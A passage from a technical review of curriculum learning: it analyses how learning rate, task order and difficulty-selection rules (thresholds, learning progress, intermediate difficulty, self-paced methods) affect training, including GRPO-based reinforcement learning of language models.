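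In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing of the decline, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high when the mathematics first appeared and lowering it only during the last 10–40% of the remaining training. This looks like the opposite of Mignacco and Mori's advice to lower the learning rate at the switch. The difference is probably because their hard examples add noise to a rule the network has already partly learned, whereas mathematical text contains a lot of new material. Whether to lower the learning rate at a switch may therefore depend on how much new material the next task contains.

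A falling learning rate can also make order seem unimportant. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) compared ten orders of the same conflicting training data for language models with 7 billion parameters. The spread in results between orders was about five times as large with a constant learning rate as with a declining one.

All of these experiments used supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the learning rate also affects how soon the learner finds the next reward, because the policy collects its own data. Sharply lowering the learning rate at the switch between tasks could do harm if the next task required new behaviour.

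### When to return to an old task

*Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024) applied the same method to a learner that must keep its old skills. A small network first mastered one task, then had a fixed amount of time to learn another. The program could use either task at any moment to minimize the average error on both at the end.

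The best schedule began with the new task alone, then alternated between the two tasks once the error on the new one had fallen to about the level of the old one. The exact order in this second phase hardly mattered, and even a random mixture did nearly as well. Mixing the tasks from the start, with the same total share of each, did worse because early practice on the old task takes time away from the new one when there is most to learn.

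Mori and colleagues tried this simple rule on pictures of clothing. With little time for the new task, never returning to the old one worked best. With more time, mixing the tasks throughout worked almost as well as the rule. The rule did best overall because it adapts to the time available.

When the network had to learn both tasks from scratch, the best schedule was only slightly better than a random mixture. This agrees with the rule, since the errors start out about equal and there is no reason to concentrate on one task first. Mori and colleagues caution that their method finds schedules that meet a necessary condition for being the best, but a better schedule may exist.

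### What to test on a deep network

The two theories can give different best paces because they minimize different quantities. Excess work includes every addition to the gap along the path, just as dynamic regret includes every episode. Mignacco and Mori count only the error at the end, so a learner following their schedules can perform poorly for most of training. The friction rule also assigns no value to practice on the target task once the learner reaches it. A designer who cares only about the final result might move through the earlier tasks faster than the rule prescribes and use the time saved to practice the target.

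Researchers could test the friction rule on robots like those of Li and colleagues, which learned to move at a gradually rising target speed. They would first train for a long time at several fixed speeds to estimate the best possible return at each one. Then they would raise the target speed at a constant pace and measure how much each increase added to the gap between the actual and best possible return, which gives the friction along the path. The theory predicts that doubling the training time halves the excess work, and that time shares proportional to √ζ do better than equal shares or shares proportional to ζ. Researchers can calculate the expected gain in advance, and it may be small. If friction is four times as high on one half of the path as on the other, the best schedule reduces the excess work by only 10%, which differences between runs could easily hide, so a useful test needs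 a path with a sharp peak in friction.

An experiment to test Mignacco and Mori's prediction would need two schedules, easy-hard and easy-hard-easy, each run both with a constant learning rate and with one that drops at the first switch. If they are right, the final easy phase will help only when the learning rate is constant. The easy and hard rewards would have to favour the same behaviour, because in the model a single rule gives the correct answer for both easy and hard examples. If the easy reward favoured a different behaviour, returning to it at the end would teach the learner the wrong one.

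Mori and colleagues' rule applies when the target includes the earlier tasks. A researcher could test it by training on the new reward alone until the success rates on the old and new tasks match, then mixing the two rewards, and comparing the result with mixing from the start for the same number of attempts. Under sparse reward, the rule could fail if the new task's success rate were too low, because the learner would forget the old task without learning the new one.

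## How do practical rules decide when to raise the difficulty?

Practical pacing rules decide when to raise the difficulty using something easy to measure, such as the time elapsed or the learner's recent success rate, so they don't need a complete model of the learner.

### Following the clock

The simplest rule sets the difficulty λ, from 0 to 1, by time alone. A linear schedule that reaches the target task at time T has

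λ(t) = t/T,

and a root schedule has

λ(t) = √(t/T).

The root schedule suits a curriculum that keeps its earlier tasks. If the scheduler draws evenly from all tasks up to difficulty λ, each task's share of the practice shrinks as 1/λ. To give each batch of new tasks the same practice before the next arrives, the scheduler has to raise λ at a rate proportional to 1/λ, as the root schedule does.

Bassich and colleagues use an exponential schedule,

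λ(t) = (e^(αt/T) − 1)/(e^α − 1).

Their text describes positive values of α as giving a fast start, but by this formula they give a slow one.

| Share of time elapsed | Linear | Root | Exponential, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A fixed schedule raises the difficulty whether or not the learner is ready. Bassich and colleagues compared exponential schedules, which reached the target difficulty after 80% of training, with a rule that responded to the learner's performance. In a maze where the learner steers a ball that can only turn and accelerate forwards, the best success rate was 79.3% with a fixed schedule and 97.8% with the performance-based rule. Performance under the fixed schedule fell slightly towards the end of training. In a maze with a four-legged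 robot, the rates were 92.0% and 95.1%, a difference within the margin of error.

These schedules were partly protected against bad timing because several copies of the maze, each with a different α, trained the same policy at once. At any moment some copies were easier than others, as in a mixture. With a single schedule, the success rate in the ball maze was only 51.6%.

### Waiting for a success rate

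A threshold rule runs n attempts at the current task and advances if the share of successes reaches a set level. The result depends partly on luck. Suppose the level is 80% and n is 10. A learner with a true success rate of 60% passes 17% of the time, so over ten separate checks it has an 84% chance of passing at least once. A learner with a true rate of 80% fails about a third of the checks. With 100 attempts per check, the weaker learner passes less than once in 10,000 checks, but each check takes ten times as long.

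A high success threshold can also take a very long time to reach. If progress is proportional to p²(1 − p)², as estimated earlier for a plain policy gradient, going from a success rate of 10% to 90% takes twice as long as going from 10% to 50%, and going from 10% to 99% takes nine times as long as going from 10% to 50%. If 12% of attempts fail for reasons the learner can't control, it can pass a 90% threshold only by luck. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Navigation in Unknown Curved Tubular Conduit* (2025), which trains a drone to fly through curved tubes, uses moderate thresholds and argues that thresholds above 90% would risk stalling at intermediate curvatures.

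The performance-driven rule of Bassich and colleagues replaces the single threshold with a sliding scale. They present it as a box that friction slows down (unrelated to the friction of Adamczyk and colleagues), but their own algebra reduces it to

λ = (recent average score − initial average score) / (required gain),

kept between 0 and 1. In the ball and robot mazes, the required gain was half the best possible score. So the learner trains at a difficulty of 0.5 once it earns a quarter of the best score, and reaches the target task at half. If its success rate fell evenly from 100% on the easiest task to zero on the hardest, the rule would settle at a difficulty of 0.67, where the learner succeeds a third of the time. It would move on only as the learner improved.

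When the score drops, the formula lowers the difficulty, which can hurt performance. In a simulated football game, learners scored in 65.7% of episodes when the scheduler lowered the difficulty according to the formula and in 68.0% when it never lowered it. The best version drew a random difficulty between the formula's value and the highest level reached so far, and its learners scored in 75.8% of episodes. Tong and colleagues' rule can also return to easier tasks.

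Threshold rules also assume that the designer has put the tasks in roughly the right order. Bassich and colleagues tested how much this matters by distorting the difficulty scale. Uneven spacing did fairly little harm as long as the order stayed the same, and the scoring rate in football fell to 67.0% at worst. Scrambling the order lowered it to 21.6%, though learners in the ball maze did as well as before.

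### Following the fastest progress

Some rules need neither an order nor a threshold, because they pick the task on which the learner's score is changing fastest. In a method that Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, describe, the scheduler trains the learner on task i and calculates the change in score, r, since the last time it used that task. It then updates a running average,

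Qᵢ ← αr + (1 − α)Qᵢ,

where α now sets how much weight the newest change gets. Most of the time, the scheduler picks the task with the largest Q in absolute value, and otherwise it picks at random. Another version fits a straight line to the last few scores on each task and uses its slope.

Matiisen and colleagues tested the second version in the video game Minecraft, where the learner had to cross up to four rooms separated by walls and lava. Training directly on the four-room maze made no progress, and training on an equal mixture of five levels made slow progress. The automatic curriculum performed about as well as a hand-tuned one that changed levels at fixed times over 2 million steps, so its main benefit was that nobody had to tune those times. The averages come from only three runs.

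Noise is a serious problem for these rules because they measure differences between scores. If the learner's success rate on a task stays at 50% and the scheduler estimates it from 20 attempts at a time, two successive estimates differ by 13 percentage points on average. The scheduler needs about 800 attempts per estimate for a true change of 5 points to stand out by two standard errors. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise but delays the scheduler's response. The noise is greatest at success rates near 50%, so with few attempts the rule partly selects for medium difficulty.

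Using the absolute value of the change in score makes the scheduler return to tasks the learner is forgetting, and Matiisen and colleagues found that this improved nearly all of their methods. It can cause problems when rewards conflict. If two tasks reward reaching opposite corners of a grid, getting better at one makes the learner worse at the other. Both scores keep changing, so the scheduler may alternate between the tasks indefinitely, even if only one matters. The scheduler can also neglect a task that the learner has never solved, because its score is as flat as that of a mastered task. It can then detect that the task has become learnable only by choosing it at random.

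Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, found another way in which noise misleads these rules. Working in supervised learning, they measured "prediction gain", the drop in a network's error on a batch of examples after training on that same batch. For small updates, its expected value is

η‖average gradient‖² + η × (variance of the gradient).

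The first term is the true progress on the task, and the second is a bonus for noise. On a task with random answers, the average gradient may be zero, but the network still fits each batch a little and so appears to learn. Measuring the gain on a fresh batch from the same task removes this bias but adds random variation. In practice, the biased measure was the most consistent for ordinary networks.

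In one experiment, Graves and colleagues trained a network to copy a sequence several times. Sequences of 1 to 13 items and 1 to 13 repeats gave 169 tasks, and the target was the hardest. Training only on the target failed. The best curriculum measured progress by the growth in information stored in the network's weights, and it solved the target about twice as fast as training on an equal mixture of all the tasks. But curricula based on three other measures did much worse than the mixture, which the researchers call "a surprisingly strong benchmark".

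More recent work looks for less noisy measures. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) scores tasks by whether their gradients point in a consistent direction. Random tasks score low because their gradients point in different directions, and mastered tasks score low because their gradients are small.

### Tasks the learner sometimes solves

Intermediate-difficulty rules use the success rate itself instead of its rate of change. To see why, suppose the learner chooses between a right and a wrong action, and picks the right one with probability

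p = σ(θ − b).

Here σ is the S-shaped function from Tong and colleagues' learning rule, θ is the learner's skill and b is the difficulty of the task. The right action earns 1 and the wrong one 0. For the right action, the gradient of log π is 1 − p. REINFORCE changes θ only after a success, which happens with probability p, so the average change is

η p(1 − p).

Successes are rare when the success rate p is low, and each success changes little when p is high because the learner already favours the right action. The product p(1 − p) is greatest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% and 90%, and to about 0.01 at 1% and 99%.

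p(1 − p) is also the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, and related rules use other powers of it. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses its square root, the standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a power of 3/2 for GRPO, a method common in language-model training. All three scores peak at a 50% success rate, but they penalize very easy and very hard tasks by different amounts. A task with a 10% success rate gets 60% of the top score with the square root, 36% with p(1 − p) and 22% with the 3/2 power. The exact target matters less near the peak, since p(1 − p) is still 84% of its maximum at 30% or 70%. Even so, *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) found that targets of 30% and 70% both did worse than 50% when training a language model on number puzzles.

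A success rate of 50% doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. If the reward depends on a coin toss, p stays at 0.5 and the task keeps the highest possible score forever. (A learning-progress rule with accurate estimates would drop it.) Averages over groups of tasks can mislead too. If the tasks in a group have an average success rate μ, and their individual rates have variance τ², the average signal is

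μ(1 − μ) − τ².

If the learner always solves half of the tasks in a group and never solves the rest, μ is 0.5 and τ² is 0.25, so the signal is zero. Goldilocks RL therefore predicts how much the rewards on each question will vary, rather than the question's success rate.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a different argument for 50%. It assumes a penalty, weighted by a temperature β, for moving away from the initial policy. The KL divergence, a measure of how much two policies differ, is then at least a fixed multiple of p(1 − p) between the initial policy and the best one. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) uses the same bound to justify its own 50% target. But a lower bound doesn't show where the divergence itself is greatest. For a pass-or-fail reward, the divergence is

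log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β,

and for β = 0.1 it peaks at a success rate of 10%.

### Why another theory says 85%

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, calculated the best difficulty for a task with two possible answers, such as judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. The learner perceives the true signal Δ plus Gaussian noise, and answers according to the sign of the result. Let β now stand for the learner's precision, which is 1 divided by the size of the noise. The error rate is F(−βΔ), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Training raises β at a speed proportional to

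Δ φ(βΔ),

where φ is the bell curve. This is greatest when βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of 15.9%, or about 84% correct answers. As the learner improves, the scheduler weakens the signal to keep the error rate there.

The optimum differs from 50% mainly because of the factor Δ. With a very weak signal, the learner is right half the time by guessing, and the example contains almost nothing to learn from. In the derivation of p(1 − p), by contrast, a harder task needs more skill but gives just as much information about how to improve. We can check this by using the same curve σ for both and adding a case where harder tasks have more steps.

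| What makes a task harder | Success rate p | Speed of learning | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs more skill | σ(θ − b) | p(1 − p) | 50% |
| Its signal Δ is weaker | σ(θΔ) | Δp(1 − p) | 82% |
| It has more steps, T | σ(θ)^T | Tp(1 − σ(θ)) | 37% |

In the last row, each step uses the same skill, and all T steps must be right. Longer tasks give the learner more chances to use the skill but fewer successes, and the best trade-off is at a success rate of 1/e. If time is measured in steps instead of attempts, the factor T disappears and the shortest task is always best. No single success rate is therefore best for all curricula, and a designer choosing one has to consider what makes the harder tasks hard.

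The shape of the noise has a smaller effect. Wilson and colleagues calculated optimal accuracies of 82% and 75% for two distributions that produce extreme values more often than the Gaussian. The type of feedback doesn't seem to explain the difference from 50%, because their rule also worked in a model of monkeys that learned only from rewards.

They tested the rule on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, or as high or low. Over 5,000 training examples, they adjusted the difficulty to hold the error rate at one of six levels from 5% to 30%. Accuracy on new images peaked near the predicted error rate, and the best level beat the worst by about ten percentage points. The theory covers only two-way choices and training on one example at a time. It also depends on gradient learning. A learner that remembered every example perfectly and applied Bayes' rule would reach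 the same conclusions whatever order the examples came in.

### Adding the target task

Both theories look for the fastest learning at the moment, whether or not it helps with the target. Tzannetos and colleagues correct for this by multiplying three factors. For a pass-or-fail reward, their score for task λ is

p_λ(1 − p_λ) × p_target(1 − p_target) × similarity(λ, target).

The gradient-matching rule scores each task by the product of its gradient and the target task's gradient. In the two-action model, the gradient on a task is p(1 − p) times a vector describing the task, where p is the learner's success rate. The score is therefore the two tasks' p(1 − p) factors multiplied by the similarity of their vectors. The experiments used e^(−d) for the similarity, where d is the distance between the task parameters. Suppose the learner solves one task 50% of the time, at distance 3 from the target,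 and another 10% of the time, at distance 1. Without the target's p(1 − p), which is the same for both, their scores are 0.012 and 0.033, so the harder task scores higher.

The scheduler then picks a task with probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it favours the highest-scoring tasks. If the learner never solves the target, p_target is zero, so all scores are zero and the scheduler picks tasks at random. The curriculum therefore begins as a mixture of tasks and concentrates only when the target begins to be learnable. Scores also fall to zero once the learner has mastered the target, and Tzannetos and colleagues saw their scheduler return towards random sampling at that point.

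The rule was tested on steering a point through a narrow gate, reaching goals with high precision, moving through grid puzzles, and walking over stumps. By the end of training, agents using the rule had learned as fast as those using other methods or faster, with an especially large lead on the puzzles. When the target was an even spread of stump courses, leaving task similarity out of the rule made no difference, as expected. The rule's main weakness is its distance measure, since two tasks with similar parameters may need different skills. For example, moving a wall by a few centimetres can close a route.

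### Moving as far as performance allows

Distance-limited rules treat the curriculum as a distribution over tasks, q(λ), and move it towards the target distribution μ(λ). Klink and colleagues developed this approach for reinforcement learning in 2020 under the name self-paced learning. In one common form, the scheduler solves the following problem at each update:

minimize D(q, μ)

subject to: the average of J_λ(θ) over tasks drawn from q ≥ δ,

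and D(q, q_old) ≤ ε.

D measures the distance between two distributions, so the first line selects tasks as close to the target as possible. The second line requires the learner's expected return on the new tasks to be at least δ. The third limits how far the distribution can move in one update, because estimates of the return are unreliable for tasks very different from recent ones. If the whole path has length 1 and ε is 0.05, the curriculum takes at least 20 updates, however good the learner is.

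The early versions measured D by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same task but does not account for how far apart different tasks are. If the target is a narrow band around λ = 1, narrow bands around 0.2 and 0.3 barely overlap with it, so the measure gives little guidance on how to move from them toward the target. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that self-paced learning tends to skip intermediate tasks and restricts the task distribution to a Gaussian or uniform shape.

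The average return in the second line can also hide failures. If the learner succeeds 90% of the time on an easy task and never on the target, a mix with 56% easy tasks has an average success rate of 50%. This mix meets a requirement of δ = 0.5, although the 44% of attempts made on the target are useless.

In 2022, Klink and colleagues introduced CURROT, which replaces the KL divergence with an optimal-transport distance. This distance is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, so a task at 0.3 counts as closer to the target than one at 0.2. CURROT also requires every task in the distribution, not just the average, to meet the performance level. In Tzannetos and colleagues' experiments, CURROT eventually matched their own rule at steering through a gate, though more slowly when there was a single target. It did worse than their rule on the precise goals and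 much worse on the grid puzzles.

Choosing δ poses the same problem as choosing a threshold. If δ is too high, the distribution stays among easy tasks, and if it is too low, the learner reaches the target before it can earn a reward. Some paths also pass through impossible tasks. Bassich and colleagues could not use self-paced learning in four of their six environments, because it had no way to exclude starting positions inside walls.

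### What each rule needs

| Rule | What the scheduler measures | Extra cost | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Time | None | Length and shape |
| Threshold | Success on the current task | Waiting for reliable estimates | Level, number of attempts, step size |
| Learning progress | Change in score on every task | Repeated attempts at all tasks | Averaging period, share of random choices |
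| Intermediate difficulty | Success on every task | Attempts at all tasks, or value estimates | Target rate or degree of concentration |
| With similarity to target | The same, plus distance to the target | The same | Distance measure, degree of concentration |
| Distance-limited | Return on current and nearby tasks | An optimization problem at each update | δ, ε and the distance measure |

Estimating the success rate on 100 tasks from 20 attempts each takes 2,000 attempts, and the estimates go out of date as the learner improves. Tzannetos and colleagues avoid these extra attempts by using the value estimates their learner already produces, but those estimates may be wrong for tasks the learner has rarely tried.

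### No rule wins everywhere

The broadest comparison is in *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), which tuned several rules separately for four environments. Procgen is a set of arcade-style games, Crafter is a simplified version of Minecraft, NetHack is a long dungeon game, and Neural MMO is a world that 128 learners share. The table compares three rules with picking tasks uniformly at random. "Value error" means prioritized level replay, which returns to tasks where the learner's value estimates were most wrong.

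| Environment | Value error | Learning progress | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Better | Worse | About the same |
| Crafter | Slightly better | Better | Best |
| NetHack | About the same | Faster start, lower final score | Faster start, lower final score |
| Neural MMO | No better | No better | No better |

Differences in the tasks may explain the contrast between the environments. In Crafter, 1,024 of the 1,129 tasks were impossible, so random selection wasted about nine in ten attempts. The possible tasks also built on each other, since gathering one material gives the learner what it needs to make the next tool. In NetHack, a task was just the random number used to generate a dungeon. Two games with the same number can diverge within a few steps, so choosing the number gives the scheduler little control over the difficulty.

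Sullivan and colleagues recommend p(1 − p) as a first choice for a new problem. It did at least as well as learning progress in all four environments, and a version that samples every task in proportion to p(1 − p) has nothing to tune. They did not test threshold or distance-limited rules. Tzannetos and colleagues tested distance-limited rules, but not learning progress or thresholds. Like Bassich and colleagues, they were comparing their own methods with other people's. Sullivan (2025), in *Applying Policy Gradient Methods to Open-Ended Domains*, still describes systematic studies of curriculum learning as limited and rare outside toy environments.

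The choice of tasks may matter more than the rule. In Neural MMO, Sullivan and colleagues found that no automatic rule for choosing maps helped, but a hand-designed curriculum of progressively harder rewards did better on several measures than training on the default survival reward.

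## Does pacing matter when language models are trained by reinforcement learning?

A language model learns from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can usually solve some of the training problems from the start. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at each problem, and a program scores each final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

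The usual method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

score = (reward − group average) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If only one of the eight is right, it scores 2.65, so rare successes count for more.

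### When a group gives no signal

If all the attempts earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This happens with problems the model always solves as well as with those it never solves. *Goldilocks RL* gives the probability for a group of G attempts at a success rate of p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Success rate | No signal, 8 attempts | No signal, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
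| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 20% or 80% | 17% | 3% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |

At a success rate of 5%, training takes about three groups of eight, or 24 attempts, to produce one group that gives a signal. With groups of 16 it takes about 29 attempts, so larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts here.

GRPO therefore has some of the effect of a curriculum even when problems come in random order. Each update comes only from problems that the model solves on some attempts but not others, and these get harder as the model improves, much as in the implicit curriculum of Huang and colleagues. A scheduler can still save attempts by avoiding groups that give no signal. If it avoids them all, the share of attempts saved equals the share of such groups in a random mixture, whether that is 20% or 90%.

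### Fading out the easy problems

Parashar and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of schedules in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and two 3-billion-parameter models for 1,600 steps of GRPO, with eight attempts per problem. The main tasks were Blocksworld, Countdown and MATH, each at four levels of difficulty. Blocksworld plans had one, two, four or six moves, and Countdown problems had two to five numbers.

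An even mixture drew a quarter of the problems from each level throughout, and a traditional curriculum took the levels one at a time. A cosine schedule began with half its problems from the easiest level and none from the hardest, then gradually reversed these shares. A Gaussian schedule drew mostly from levels near a centre that moved from the easiest level to the hardest. The centre's position followed the same formula as Shin and Alvarez-Melis's pace, (t/T)^β, so a smaller β meant a faster start, and σ set how widely the schedule drew from neighbouring levels. The table shows the smallest model's accuracy on the hardest training level.

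| Schedule | Halfway along the path after | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | – | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| One level at a time | – | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Cosine | 50% of training | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 6% | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 25% | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 40% | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

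The choice of schedule made a large difference on Blocksworld and Countdown but very little on MATH. No schedule was best on every task. The fastest Gaussian schedule did best on Blocksworld but was barely better than the even mixture on Countdown. Parashar and colleagues attribute the failures of slower schedules to overfitting, since a model trained too long on one-move plans may settle on short answers. But the three Gaussian schedules differ in both pace and spread, so the results don't show which mattered.

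The paper's main comparison uses the Gaussian method's best result from three settings. This favours it over the even mixture, which has nothing to tune. Some of the differences may also be noise, since the paper reports two results for the even mixture on hard Blocksworld problems, 26.3% in one table and 21.1% in another.

The cosine schedule allows a fairer test of order because it used exactly as many problems from each level as the even mixture did. With the smallest model, it did much worse than the even mixture on Blocksworld, slightly worse on Countdown and slightly better on MATH. But with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, it scored 52.0% on hard Blocksworld problems, compared with about 38% for the even mixture.

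Parashar and colleagues also report that curricula were 2.5 to 3 times as sample-efficient as training on hard problems alone, but this figure counts only the hard problems. On Blocksworld, the middle Gaussian schedule used 3,580 hard problems and hard-only training used 12,800, though both runs used 12,800 problems in total. The even mixture used 3,200 hard problems and beat that Gaussian schedule.

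Hard-only training failed completely on Blocksworld with the smallest model, which started with a success rate of 0% on six-move plans. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started at 1%, and hard-only training reached 72.4%, compared with 53.3% for the best schedule. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight give a signal, but that was apparently enough for learning to start.

Their theory doesn't settle whether a curriculum saves samples. Let M be the number of samples that the final stage takes. In their example, each earlier stage takes about half as many samples as the next, so three stages take at most

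M(1 + 0.51 + 0.26) = 1.77M.

Parashar and colleagues then assume that direct training takes m × M samples, but they don't derive m. The curriculum needs fewer samples if m is at least 1.8. Their formula for the final stage doesn't depend on what the model learned earlier, so they account for the benefit of the easy stages only by assuming that direct training is harder.

### Letting a second model choose the problems

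*Goldilocks RL* replaces the schedule with a selector, a small language model that reads a question and predicts how much its rewards will vary. The program draws eight questions at random, then takes the one with the highest predicted variation 80% of the time and a random one of the eight otherwise. The selector keeps learning from the main model's latest results, so it can choose harder questions as the main model improves.

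This suits very large collections of problems, because the selector can judge a problem that the main model has never tried. The researchers trained on OpenMathReasoning, which has over 3 million problems, and used 16 attempts per problem. They gave every method eight processors and used one of them for the selector, so that the comparison would include the compute used for selection. The table compares Goldilocks with random choice and with PCL, an earlier method that predicts the success rate and aims for a fixed target. The last column shows how many fewer steps Goldilocks needed to match the final accuracy of random choice.

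| Model | Random choice | PCL | Goldilocks | Steps saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 37.5 | 44.6 | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.0 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 42% |
| Phi-4-mini | 40.1 | 38.4 | 44.3 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 50.6 | 52.6 | 49% |

The gain on Qwen2.5-1.5B held up over four runs. The averages were 44.5% and 40.3%, and runs differed by well under a point. PCL did worse than random choice on four of the five models, so a selector can easily make results worse. With Qwen2.5-7B, PCL kept the average reward closer to 50%, but many more of its groups gave no signal.

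On Polaris, a smaller collection of about 50,000 problems, the gains over random choice ranged from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. With Qwen2.5-7B, a method that tracked past results on each question scored 38.9%, compared with 36.0% for the selector. Questions in Polaris came up often enough for such records to be useful.

Other recent studies support selecting problems by difficulty. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a curriculum that adjusted to the model used 13,100 examples per pass and beat random sampling with 100,000. But it only matched two simpler methods that dropped the easy questions and used 100,000 examples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that problems the starting model could solve within a limited number of attempts trained it better than problems it persistently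 failed to solve.

### One step too far

Selectors like these usually aim for medium difficulty. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested whether training should eventually move to harder problems. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their scheduler used a problem only if the model's number of right answers in eight attempts fell within the current range. The range was 5–7 in the first stage and shifted down by one each time accuracy on a separate set of problems stopped improving.

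| Training | Test accuracy, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| All problems, random order | 64.4% |
| Medium difficulty throughout (3–5 right) | 64.5% |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to 2–4 right | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 updates at 1–3 right | 64.1% |

In all three runs, moving one step beyond medium difficulty was better than staying there, but accuracy fell after the next step. The gains were small. The comparison is slightly conservative because the first three rows show each run's best test result, while the staged result's checkpoint was chosen without test scores. The final drop is harder to interpret because it compares the best checkpoint from one stage with a later checkpoint from the next, and Li and colleagues did not report test accuracy after 100 more updates at the earlier difficulty.

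### When order made no difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, expected curricula to help with deductive reasoning, because hard problems consist of the same steps as easy ones. To avoid problems the models might already have seen, they generated new arithmetic word problems and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. They trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on schedules that included easy to hard, hard to easy, mixed ranges and uniform sampling, and gave every schedule the same number of updates.

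Easy-to-hard training had no consistent advantage with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The table shows GRPO results on arithmetic problems longer than any in training. In the "chain" problems, each step used the previous step's result, and in the "parts" problems, a single step combined many quantities.

| Test problems | Model | Before training | Uniform | Easy to hard |
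|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, 11 or more steps | Llama3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Chains, 11 or more steps | Llama3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Chains, 11 or more steps | Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Parts, 16 or more quantities | Llama3.2-1B | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Parts, 16 or more quantities | Llama3.2-3B | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Parts, 16 or more quantities | Qwen3-0.6B | 51% | 59% | 58% |

Training made a very large difference in some cases, but the order made almost none. Answer lengths were also similar under every schedule. Mordig and colleagues point out that a curriculum might still speed up learning without changing the final accuracy.

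Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*) found that uniform mixing beat a three-stage curriculum, which beat a six-stage one. They pretrained a model with 107 million parameters on short, simple problems about people and objects, then trained it with GRPO on 220,000 harder ones. The ranking was the same for two kinds of reasoning, and whether difficulty meant longer chains or more distracting facts. However, it was based on scores averaged over all levels of difficulty. The curricula did better than uniform mixing on the harder problems and worse on the rest, so a designer who cares only about hard problems might prefer a curriculum.

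In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of data selection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B 12 times with each of 13 methods on mathematics, logic and science. Uniform GRPO raised average accuracy by 7.8 points. None of the eight methods that selected or reweighted attempts was clearly better, and the gap between the best and worst averages was about one point. Three methods that changed the mix of subjects during training also failed to beat an equal mix. One of them, like the learning-progress rules of Matiisen and colleagues, favoured subjects in which the model's rewards were changing fastest.

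These methods selected groups only after the model had written its attempts, so they could not reduce the computation needed to write them. One filter kept a group only if two or three of its five attempts were right. Even at a success rate of 50%, this discards 38% of groups, although only 6% give no training signal. Liang and colleagues didn't test an easy-to-hard order within a subject.

### Easy for whom?

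A curriculum also depends on how the designer measures difficulty. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on the same 20,000 worked mathematics problems in different orders. They measured difficulty by features of the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps, and by the model's responses, such as the probability it assigned to its answers.

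Whether easy-to-hard or hard-to-easy order worked better depended on the model, the test and the measure of difficulty. Llama3.1-8B scored 60.4% on GSM8K when it trained on problems with few steps first, 70.9% in the reverse order and 62.5% in random order. When difficulty was measured by how low a probability the model assigned to its answers, easy-to-hard order gave the higher score, 65.4% against 60.2%. On the harder MATH test, Gemma3-4B scored 25.8% when it started with problems with few steps and 19.5% in the reverse order.

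Each test had only 512 problems, so a single score has a standard error of about two points, and many of the smaller differences could be noise. The experiments show that a ranking of difficulty can be misleading. But they used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model can learn from every worked solution, so they don't test whether easy problems help a model earn its first rewards.

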